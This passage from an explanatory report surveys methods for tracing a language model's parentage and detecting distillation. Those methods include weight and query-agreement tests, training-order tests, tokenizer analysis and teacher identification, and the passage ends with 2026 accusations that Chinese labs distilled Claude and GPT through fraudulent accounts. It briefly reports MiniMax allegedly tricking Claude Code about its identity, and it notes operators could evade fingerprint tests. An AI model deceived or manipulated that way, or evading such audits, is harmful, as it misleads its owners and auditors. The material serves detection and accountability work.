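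Like Thakur and Khoury's comparison, the permutation test cannot show which model descended from the other. If two developers used the same software, design and random seed, their models would begin with identical weights, and the test might find a match even though neither developer had copied from the other. Such models are independent under Cisco's definition but not under the test's null hypothesis.

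If no weights match, the analyst can rule out only the candidates tested, and only to the extent that the test can detect weights that have been disguised. The model may still have been distilled from another, because a student trained from random weights need not end up with weights like its teacher's. For Marlin, a weight comparison would reveal the base model from Seoul but not the American chatbot.

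## Testing a model that can only be queried

If Marlin's developer sells access to the model without releasing its weights, an analyst can only send prompts and read the answers. Token counts or familiar phrases may have suggested a candidate parent, such as the open model from Seoul. The analyst can measure how often Marlin agrees with that model, but needs to compare the result with how often Marlin agrees with models it can't have come from, because any two competent models will continue "The capital of France is" with the same word.

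### Agreement above the background

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The analyst writes short random prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, since nearly every model continues it with "be". The analyst sends the same prompts to the suspect, to the candidate parent and to several control models, which should have similar abilities but no connection with the suspect. Only the first token of each answer counts. The similarity of two models over T prompts is

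μ = (number of prompts on which both give the same first token) / T

Suppose Marlin agrees with the Seoul model on 450 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 400. The standard test for comparing two proportions gives

z = (0.450 − 0.400) / √(2 × 0.425 × 0.575 / 1,000) ≈ 2.3

If Marlin were no closer to the Seoul model than to the control, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time. The analyst repeats the calculation for every control and names the Seoul model as the parent only if Marlin is significantly closer to it than to every control. Making many comparisons raises the probability of a false positive, so most of the thresholds are stricter than the usual 5%. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next smallest at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05.

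An analyst with no particular parent in mind can test a list of candidates. The test finds the model closest to the suspect and measures how much closer it is than all the others. If the closest model is a control, the test does not identify a parent.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One benchmark had about 100 models with one to four billion weights, and the other had 531 smaller models, some with only 30 million. In this table, precision is the share of named parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

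| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. Recall could not have been much higher, because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases in one benchmark and 89% in the other. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagreed cut the number needed from 3,000 to 500, with about the same accuracy. This would help with a service that charges for every query.

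More data made the test less precise because, with enough prompts, even a slight resemblance becomes statistically significant, whatever caused it. With 3,000 prompts, luck alone would produce the same gap between 45% and 40% less than once in 10,000 tests. The 5% error rate accounts for luck in the choice of prompts, but not for the possibility that two models are alike for some reason other than descent.

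The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included medical and programming models. If an analyst compares a programming model only with general chatbots, almost any other programming model will look like its parent.

### Independent models that agree

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a pair of models on which this test fails. Both belong to Pythia, a family of research models, and have 1.4 billion weights. Pythia's developers trained them separately, one on a large public dataset and the other on the same dataset with the duplicates removed.

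| Compared with Pythia 1.4B | Derived from it? | Same next token |
|---|---|---|
| A chat version | Yes | 82% |
| The version trained without duplicates | No | 80% |
| A version fine-tuned on software documentation | Yes | 77% |
| Phi-2, the closest control | No | 65% |

The independent version resembled Pythia 1.4B more closely than a real derivative of Pythia 1.4B did. The test would have classified the two versions as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The conditions were unfavourable, though, because the prompts came from the dataset itself instead of being random, and none of the controls belonged to the Pythia family. A control trained on the same data would probably have prevented the mistake, but developers seldom disclose their data, so an analyst may not know which model to add.

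In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how much shared data matters. They used 250 fixed probes, mostly unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Bhutan is", plus pieces of code and questions in Chinese and other languages. For each probe, they took the 20 tokens each model ranked highest. The overlap is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists with 10 tokens in common score 10/30. They then subtracted the overlap between answers to different probes, to correct for words that models rank highly whatever the probe.

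| Relationship | Pairs | Overlap | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned from a known base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes from one family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| None known | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The top two rows have only three pairs each, so their order means little. But models from other organisations trained on the Pythia dataset, including one that wasn't a transformer, also scored far above the unrelated pairs. A high overlap can therefore mean inherited weights or shared data, and Wu and colleagues recommend the method for narrowing a list of candidates, not as proof.

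They tested this use on five models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning other companies' models. The true base was among the top two of 33 candidates every time, but it came first only once. When the team removed the base and its closest relatives from the list, the leading candidate was less than 1% ahead of the next in four of the five cases. A tiny lead may therefore mean that the true source is missing from the list, as Xiaomi was from most guesses about Hunter Alpha, but the team hasn't established how small a lead would suggest this.

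TokenPrint is only partly a black-box method. Most of its results come from calculations inside the model, two layers before the end. Using the final output worked slightly better, even with only the top five tokens for each probe, but few commercial services reveal that many.

### The order of the training data

A palimpsest is a parchment that somebody has scraped clean and written on again, leaving traces of the earlier text. Language models have a similar property, because they remember examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues, who include Sally Zhu from the work on comparing weights, used this to build a test that needs no assumption about how similar unrelated models are. The developer of the possible parent has to run it:

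1. Before pretraining, the developer shuffles the training examples and records their order. Most developers shuffle anyway.
2. The developer later draws a random sample, for instance 100,000 passages of 64 tokens, and looks up when the model saw each one.
3. The developer obtains the probability that the suspect model gives to each passage.
4. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the developer divides each probability by the one from an unrelated reference model.
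5. The developer ranks the passages by the result and calculates the correlation between this ranking and the training order.

If the suspect comes from the developer's model, later passages should tend to rank higher. A suspect with no connection to that training run may still have learned from the same passages, but its probabilities don't depend on how the developer shuffled them, so every training order is equally likely given its ranking. Five passages have 120 possible orders, so an unrelated suspect has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking them exactly in training order. For larger samples, a known formula gives the chance of any particular correlation. The p-value is therefore exact, as long as the developer shuffled the data randomly.

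The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. These are some of the results for models tested against the training order of their base:

| Suspect | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, fine-tuned as an assistant | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴⁴ |
| Pythia 6.9B, fine-tuned on instructions | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Pythia 1.4B, fine-tuned as an assistant | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Pythia 1.4B, fine-tuned for finance | 0.64 |
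| OLMo 7B Instruct | 1 × 10⁻²³ |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| OLMo 7B Instruct, July 2024 version | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Of more than 40 fine-tuned models from Pythia and OLMo, two families of open research models, all but six had p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower. The three clearest failures were small Pythia models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fine-tuning that erased the evidence had also damaged the models. Llama 3 8B, which has no connection with Pythia, had p-values of 0.23 and 0.13 when tested against two different Pythia training orders.

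A separate experiment on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights varied the number of tokens and the reference model:

| Reference model | 4 million tokens | 12 million | 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.16 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| A separate Pythia model of the same size | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

A good reference model helped more than extra tokens. The trace fades slowly with further training. After an OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, the team could still detect the order of its first pass through the data, using 64 million tokens of queries. For a later version trained on 2.3 trillion further tokens, they needed 256 million.

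The test also exposed a labelling error. The files for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights describe it as the version trained on data with duplicates removed. Its p-value was 0.91 for that version's training order and about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the training order of the version with duplicates, so the developers had probably uploaded the wrong model. Researchers had been using this model to study how training works.

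The Seoul laboratory could run this test on Marlin if it had kept its records, but an outside analyst usually couldn't. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute doesn't have DeepSeek's training data, so it couldn't have used the test on Agentaus 1. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of only part of their data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others can check the result.

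The test also works best if the suspect's operator reveals token probabilities. If the service returns only text, the developer can send it the start of a passage and check whether the model produces the correct next token. One attempt at each of three million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo 7B. The team estimated that a full test would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, assuming about 56 million separate requests. A provider would probably notice that many requests and might block them.

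A tiny p-value shows that a model is connected to the training order, but not that it inherited weights. The test links Pythia models of different sizes to the same training order because they all saw the data in that order, even though they share no weights. Distillation might also pass on some trace of the order, but the fine-tuned models in the experiments had all inherited weights.

The exactness also depends on the accuser's honesty. A dishonest developer could query the suspect first, sort the passages by its answers and present the result as the original training order. I would want the developer to have published a cryptographic hash of the order before the suspect model appeared.

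Sometimes the developer has no service to query, only text, such as the posts of a social media account. The developer can look for phrases from its training data in that text and check whether they come disproportionately from late in training. This took more than a million tokens to give even moderate evidence. Alternatively, the developer can repeat the last part of training several times with the data reshuffled, then check whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the copies. For OLMo 2 7B, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001, though this p-value is approximate. In tests on very small models, the method stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1% as many documents as in pretraining.

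### Shared mistakes

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoided the problem of shared data by using the order of training. Another approach, which goes back to work on image classifiers (programs that sort pictures into categories), is to choose questions on which independent models are unlikely to agree. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, compared published methods for recognising stolen classifiers with a very simple baseline. Because good models mostly agree on the right answers but differ in their mistakes, they took images that the original model had misclassified and checked whether the suspect model got them wrong in the same way.

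The baseline did about as well as the best of the complicated methods, and better on one set of flower pictures. Godinot and colleagues concluded that the field needed harder benchmarks and proper comparisons with simple methods. If the unrelated models in a benchmark are very different from the original, almost any method can tell them apart.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, applied a similar idea to language models, using multiple-choice questions so that differences in wording don't matter. They took 3,000 exam questions from MMLU, a public collection, and rotated the four options so that each appeared once under each letter. They kept questions to which the source model consistently gave the same wrong answer by a clear margin and an unrelated model rarely did, then used the best 40 as the fingerprint. The suspect's score is the share of its answers, over 160 queries,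 that match the source's.

One example used Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B as the source. On the 40 chosen questions, its chat version gave the same answer as the source to 39, while a separately trained Qwen3 model matched on only 10. On 40 random questions, the chat version matched on 32 and the Qwen3 model on 21.

The full trial covered 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, drawn from 56 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. Both figures could change noticeably with different models, because the related pairs were few and came from only seven families, and only about seven unrelated pairs were flagged. The method needs the source model's token probabilities, and both models must be able to answer multiple-choice questions reliably.

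### Several possible parents

A model can have several sources, either because it was made by merging models or because its parent was itself derived from another model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test that returns a set of possible sources. The analyst measures how far the suspect's answers are from each candidate's, then checks whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. To estimate what chance would produce, the analyst shuffles the distances among the candidates for each prompt. If the closest candidate passes this check, the analyst adds it to the set and repeats the process with the remaining candidates until none passes.

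With enough prompts, the set should include every true ancestor on the list at least 95% of the time. The team tested the method on 455 models with 135 million to 3 billion weights, usually with 100,000 prompts. When 2 of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average.

Testing a long list of candidates together has an advantage over testing each one separately, because false alarms accumulate across separate tests. If an analyst ran 50 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92%. In the team's comparison, methods that examined candidates one at a time did worse as the list grew, especially when the list contained no parent.

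But the guarantee covers missed ancestors, not models wrongly named as ancestors, so a method that returned the whole candidate list every time would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover an ancestor missing from that list. Qiu and colleagues prove that the set will shrink to the true ancestors, but only if every ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated candidate. This condition can fail, as the two Pythia models show. The team presents the method as a screening step before more demanding checks, which seems the right use for it.

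Image generators raise the same problem, since a company can fine-tune somebody else's model and say it trained its own. In *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Ha, Ding and colleagues give a suspect model detailed prompts and extract visual features from its pictures. They compare the distribution of these features with those of known base models, then test whether the suspect is a fine-tuned version of one of them or was trained from scratch. The data they published in 2025 include 3,000 images from each of eight base models, among them Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX. They report high accuracy, even with edited images or slightly altered weights. Because the system can classify a model as trained from scratch, it doesn't have to match every suspect to the closest known model, but it can identify a parent only if the right base model is in its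 collection.

### Models hundreds of times larger

The largest model in the trials by Nikolić and colleagues had 4 billion weights. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion, about 170 times as many. The other trials also used models much smaller than DeepSeek V3, with up to 14 billion weights in Stemma's and 32 billion in TokenPrint's main one.

The palimpsestic test may work better on larger models, because they memorize more of their training data. The p-value for the unmodified Pythia model was about 10⁻²³ at 1.4 billion weights and 10⁻¹⁸⁴ at 12 billion. Very large models may also get less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, though by one account Cursor used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as had gone into its base model.

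Tests of ordinary agreement may get harder to use, because capable models give the same correct answers. Wu and colleagues tried their probes on DeepSeek V3 through its commercial service and compared its usual first token with those of 13 small models. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B agreed with it on 86% of probes, and a Mistral model on 53%. The higher score was not evidence that Qwen3 came from DeepSeek, because several models from Chinese laboratories scored about as high, including ones with no known connection to DeepSeek. Questions about capital cities are too easy for this purpose. Stemma's approach avoids easy questions, but a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so the analyst would need harder exams to find enough mistakes.

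Error rates are hard to measure for models this large because there are few independent ones to test. Hundreds of small models are available as controls, but far fewer developers have pretrained a model with hundreds of billions of weights, and many of those developers use similar data. Twenty independent models are too few to establish a 1% false-positive rate. I would treat the results on small models as evidence that the methods can work, not as error rates for a model like Hunter Alpha. Before using a method in a dispute, analysts could at least check it on large models whose ancestry is known, such as HUMAIN M3 and MiniMax M3.

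### One method, very different scores

Most comparisons of these methods come from teams proposing a new one, and the results depend heavily on the setup. Nikolić and colleagues' method detected 80–90% of derived models in their own trial. In Stemma's main trial, the same method detected 19% at a 1% false-positive rate, and three other black-box methods did no better.

Much of this difference came from the prompt format. A chat service wraps each message in a template that marks it as a user's turn, whereas a raw pretrained model continues the text. Stemma's main trial often compared a raw source with a suspect behind a chat template. When Zhang and colleagues used raw text for both, the older method ranked related pairs above unrelated ones 98.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% for Stemma. Stemma did better at the 1% threshold, detecting 90% of related pairs against 82% for the best alternative.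 An analyst who can get raw continuations from a service might therefore do well with either method. Stemma appears much more reliable through an ordinary chat window, though its developers chose the models and set up the rival methods.

Shared benchmarks like LeaFBench make these choices less important by letting researchers test different methods on the same models. *SetPrint* (2026) describes a method that rewords a set of queries and compares how two models' answers change. On LeaFBench, it outperformed the other training-free black-box methods it was compared with. This ranking comes from SetPrint's developers, so an independent test would be more convincing.

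Scores from different trials are also hard to compare because they often measure different things. Precision depends on what share of the tested models are really related, but a false-positive rate doesn't, so 95% precision in one trial can't be compared with a 1% false-positive rate in another.

### System prompts, web search, compression and routing

An operator can change a model's answers without changing its weights, for example by using web search or a system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede the user's message. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 such variations on each of seven chat models, including role-play instructions, retrieved documents, step-by-step reasoning and different levels of randomness. Stemma detected 93.5% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate, while no other method detected more than 23%.

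Mismatched prompt templates may have hurt the other methods more than the role-play and retrieved documents did. When the source was also a chat model, so the templates matched, the method of Nikolić and colleagues detected 45% and the best of the other rivals 61%. Both figures were higher than in the main trial, although the pairs were different. An analyst should therefore match the prompt format first. It also helps to turn off web search and randomness when the service allows it, as the Australian Strategic Policy Institute did with Agentaus 1.

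Quantisation does less damage. Wu and colleagues quantised two models with 32 billion weights each and compared them with the originals. The overlap was 0.92 with 8-bit weights and 0.82 to 0.85 with 4-bit. The highest overlap between any two different models was 0.81, for a base model and its chat version, so 4-bit quantisation can change a model's answers about as much as light fine-tuning does.

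This stability helps an analyst trace a model's parent, but it doesn't help a customer who suspects that a provider is serving a cheap compressed copy of the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that fingerprints fail to detect such substitutions because they are designed to survive small changes. To check whether two models are exactly the same, the customer would need a test that is sensitive to quantisation and fine-tuning, like the one the paper proposes.

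Routing means sending different requests to different models, often to save money. Suppose Marlin agrees with the Seoul model on 60% of prompts, against a background of 40%, but the service sends 30% of requests at random to an unrelated small model. The measured agreement falls to

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

The lead over the background shrinks from 20 points to 14, and the analyst needs about twice as many prompts to reach the same confidence. Routing by subject is worse, because if the service sends short exam questions to the small model, Stemma will fingerprint that model and miss Marlin altogether.

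An analyst can look for routing by repeating some prompts over several days with the temperature set to zero. If the answers keep switching between the same two versions, the service may be using two models, although a change of hardware can also alter an answer. Comparing results across different kinds of prompts would help reveal routing by subject.

Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with, and neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested it. An operator who recognised the test prompts could answer them with another model or add noise. Stemma's questions come from a public collection, so a developer could also train a model to change its answers to them. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions, which the analyst would have to replace once the operator had seen them.

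## Inferring the training recipe and the use of another model's outputs

When no candidate parent matches a model's weights or answers, its developer may have trained it from scratch. Outsiders can still ask what text the developer used and whether another company's model, called a teacher, wrote some of it. The tokenizer file gives a fairly good idea of the mix of text. Traces of a teacher are much fainter, and the main accusations in 2026 that developers trained on a teacher's outputs rest on the teachers' owners' records, which the owners have mostly not published.

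### The order of merges in a tokenizer

Most developers build their tokenizers with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. Then it counts again and merges the next most common pair, until the vocabulary is full. The tokenizer file lists the merges in order because the software needs that order to split new text.

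*Data Mixture Inference* (2024), by Hayase and colleagues, uses this list to work out what the sample contained. Suppose an analyst takes equal amounts of English prose and program code and counts three pairs:

| Pair | Count in English | Count in code |
|---|---|---|
| "he" | 40 | 5 |
| Two spaces | 0 | 80 |
| "in" | 30 | 10 |

If a share c of the developer's sample was code, the three counts would be in proportion to 40 − 35c, 80c and 30 − 20c. Suppose the tokenizer merged "he" first, then the two spaces, then "in". For "he" to come before the spaces, 40 − 35c must be at least 80c, so c is at most about 0.35. For the spaces to come before "in", 80c must be at least 30 − 20c, so c is at least 0.30. The order of just three merges therefore limits the share of code to between 30% and about 35%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and linear programming, a standard optimisation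 method, finds the mixture that fits them best.

Hayase and colleagues recovered the proportions with high precision for tokenizers whose samples they knew. They then estimated that languages other than English made up 39% of the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer and 47% for Mistral NeMo's, and that code made up about 60% for both GPT-3.5's and Claude's. An analyst could use the same method to check the K2 Team's figure of 24% Arabic.

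The estimate describes the text used to train the tokenizer, which may have a different mix from the text the model later trained on. Another developer may also have chosen that text. Hayase and colleagues found that Meta had extended GPT-3.5's tokenizer for Llama 3, mainly to handle more languages, so much of Llama 3's merge list reflects OpenAI's choices. The analyst also needs examples of each kind of text that might be in the mix, so they won't discover a kind they didn't think of.

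### One document or a whole dataset

A newspaper might want to know whether a developer trained a model on its articles. Tests for this, known as membership inference, rely on models predicting text they were trained on slightly better than other text. For a single article, the difference is usually too small to use. Some articles are easier to predict than others, and the article may have appeared only once among trillions of training tokens. The model may also have been trained on quotations and near-copies from other websites. The palimpsestic test also needs a great many passages, because each one reveals so little.

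Many documents together can reveal much more. Suppose training on an article improves its score by one twentieth of the usual spread between articles. Anyone who judged single articles by that score would be right about 51% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. But if the newspaper compares the average of 10,000 articles that were in the training set with that of 10,000 similar articles that were not, the expected gap is

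0.05 / √(2/10,000) ≈ 3.5 standard errors,

and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tests. Maini, Jia and colleagues took this step from single texts to whole collections in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024).

The second set of articles is hard to find because it must resemble the first in every way except that the model wasn't trained on it. If the newspaper uses articles it published after the model's release, it will find a gap between the two sets even if the developer never used its archive, because the model was trained on other sources that cover the older events. Unpublished drafts would be better if the newspaper had chosen at random which ones to publish, but few newspapers do that. A positive result also doesn't show how the developer got the articles, since other websites copy them.

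### What a student takes from its teacher

A student model trained on another model's answers learns from everything in them, including features its developer never noticed. It may pick up phrases the teacher model uses often, a tendency to restate the question, or the teacher's choice of characters. It is also trained to repeat any mistakes in the answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use non-standard characters unusually often, and that o1's students learn to do the same.

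Refusals are less dependable evidence, because the developer can discard them all before training. Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. A student can also learn behaviour that its teacher doesn't normally show. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. A student trained on these outputs would learn to avoid Chinese political topics even though its teacher was an American model.

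The name a model gives itself is the easiest trace to remove, because a developer can search for "Claude" in the training examples and replace it. A more elaborate method is to change the teacher model's outputs before collecting them. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into believing it was a MiniMax product. If this worked, the conversations would have needed less cleaning.

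A model may also identify itself as ChatGPT or Claude when nobody has deliberately copied either. Since late 2022, people have posted chatbot conversations on forums and used chatbots to write web pages, and developers collect this text with the rest of their training data. A model trained on thousands of conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT may give the same answer when asked who it is. The most popular chatbots account for the most chatbot text online, so models will tend to misidentify themselves as the products of the companies most likely to complain of distillation.

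An analyst can sometimes tell the two explanations apart if the developer has published versions of the model from before and after fine-tuning. If the earlier version already calls itself ChatGPT when given the start of a conversation, web text is enough to explain it. If the behavior appears only after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning examples probably contained it, although the developer may have taken them from a public collection without querying OpenAI's models.

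### Comparing a model with its earlier version

*Who Taught You That?* (2025) reports that you can't reliably identify a student's teacher by choosing the candidate whose answers most resemble the student's, or the one that finds the student's answers most probable. For images, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, construct inputs that should separate the candidates, then choose the candidate whose outputs agree best with the student's.

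Rawat and colleagues instead measure how a language model has changed since an earlier version, which they call the reference. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and measure how surprising every answer is to the student and to the reference. The score is

score = (reference's average surprise per token) − (student's average surprise per token)

Suppose teacher A writes very predictable text, with a surprisal of 1.0 under the reference and 0.9 under the student. For teacher B's text, the values are 1.8 and 1.4. The student predicts A's text better than B's, but its surprisal is 0.4 lower than the reference's on B's text and only 0.1 lower on A's, so B is the better candidate.

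To test this, the team fine-tuned four small models on roughly 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, using two sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. They kept the 19 students that had improved and tested each on questions it hadn't been trained on. The method identified the right teacher among four candidates for all 19. Choosing the teacher whose text the student rated most probable, without a reference, succeeded for only two, which is worse than guessing. In one experiment, the right teacher already ranked first after 32 training examples.

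The method also identified the right teacher out of ten candidates for seven public models that their developers had distilled from DeepSeek R1. This was a more realistic test because the team mostly did not know the full training details of these models.

It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates was the teacher, because one of them will always come first. The team looked at how far the leader was ahead of the runner-up and set a threshold using other models whose teachers they knew. Then they removed the true teacher from the list to see whether the test would wrongly accuse another model:

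| Models tested | Threshold set using | True teacher detected | Wrong model accused after removing the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 small students | Other students, same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| 19 small students | Other teachers only | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| 7 students of DeepSeek R1 | Other students of R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The second row is closest to the conditions of a real accusation, because nobody has a set of confirmed, secretly trained students of Claude to set the threshold with. Five false accusations in 19 is far too many to rely on the test in a dispute, though four of the five came from the same missing teacher. The test also missed six of the seven students of Llama 3.3, whose answers contain no long reasoning.

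The method relies heavily on the teacher's reasoning. When the team gave it only R1's final answers, it failed to identify the teacher of any of the seven public models. OpenAI doesn't reveal o1's original reasoning, so the method is weakest for the kind of closed model that companies say others are distilling. It also needs the probability that the student assigns to text the analyst supplies, and few commercial services reveal this.

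The choice of reference can also spoil the result. For one student of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the method worked when the reference was an earlier model fine-tuned to follow instructions, but failed completely when it was the raw pretrained version. Comparing two versions also cancels only what they have in common. If the later version was trained on newer web pages that contained more text by ChatGPT, it could become more like ChatGPT without deliberate distillation.

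Rawat and colleagues then tested three disputed cases, and they describe the results as preliminary. In one, the final version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly resembled DeepSeek R1 more than the preview version had. The dates fit, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, between Alibaba's release of the preview in November 2024 and the final version in March 2025. This is suggestive evidence that one Chinese model was trained on another's outputs.

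For DeepSeek R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. R1's preference for o1's unusual characters scored 0.94, against 0.06 to 0.07 for students that the team had knowingly trained on o1's answers. A gap more than ten times larger looks more like a sign that the reference model was a poor match than like stronger proof that R1 was trained on o1's answers. The team used DeepSeek-MoE-16B as the reference, which is a much smaller and older model than R1.

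The method gave an odd answer for GPT-OSS, ranking R1 and the QwQ preview highest. Lacking a suitable earlier version, the team used GPT-2 XL, which is several generations older, so they treated this result as highly uncertain. If R1 had learned from o1, its text could resemble that of OpenAI's own models. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work and had accused DeepSeek of distillation that year. However, the paper's caveats apply equally to the result about R1.

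These experiments covered students with one teacher and one final stage of training. Rawat and colleagues don't know which model their method would name if one wrote the answers and another rewrote them. A teacher's owner can also plant a watermark, a statistical pattern in its model's text that a student may inherit, but the researchers cite work in which further processing weakened or removed such marks.

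### What the teacher's owner can see

The owner of a teacher model can check its server logs to see which accounts sent requests, when, how they paid and what they asked for. A single request for careful data analysis looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts that start and stop together suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

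| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says links them to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

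Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. The evidence against MiniMax is the most persuasive, because Anthropic was watching the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers might also switch quickly, but few of them send millions of requests through fraudulent accounts.

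The post described this evidence without releasing it. It contained no raw logs, account names or network addresses, and the one prompt it quoted was an approximation of the real ones. Anthropic had reasonable grounds for withholding this material, since releasing it would show the accused how they were found and might expose other customers. But outsiders then have to trust Anthropic about the hardest step, linking an account to a company. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so some of the traffic could easily have been misattributed.

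Server logs can reveal forms of distillation that leave little trace in a student model's writing. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. A student trained on those grades would not be trained on any text by Claude, so a comparison of phrasing would probably find nothing. But the logs cannot show whether a developer then used Claude's answers for training, for testing or for writing its own software. The US agencies reported that MiniMax engineers used Claude Code for internal programming, which would generate many requests even if no model were trained on the outputs.

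OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February. In the memo, OpenAI said it had detected new methods of getting around its defences, according to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026). According to The News, OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party routers that hid the source, and said that they had written code to collect outputs automatically. In July, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). His caution suggests that even a company with its own logs may need time to connect suspicious requests with a particular finished model.

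The reported number of exchanges grew quickly. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to US senators in which Anthropic counted nearly 29 million exchanges from 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation.

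ClawBeat also lists two methods that complicate attribution. Some laboratories silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude, so a customer who thought they were testing a Chinese model might have been reading Claude's answers. Others bought transcripts of conversations from resellers, in which case the teacher's logs would contain the conversations but might not identify the laboratory that later trained on them.

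### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI put the US government's authority behind the accusations. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and gave unusually specific pairs of teachers and students:

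| Company | Student models named | Some of the alleged teachers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, V3 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | GPT-4o for K2, Claude Fable 5 for K3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen family | Claude models, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | M2 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| StepFun | Step 4 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |

They accused Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026.

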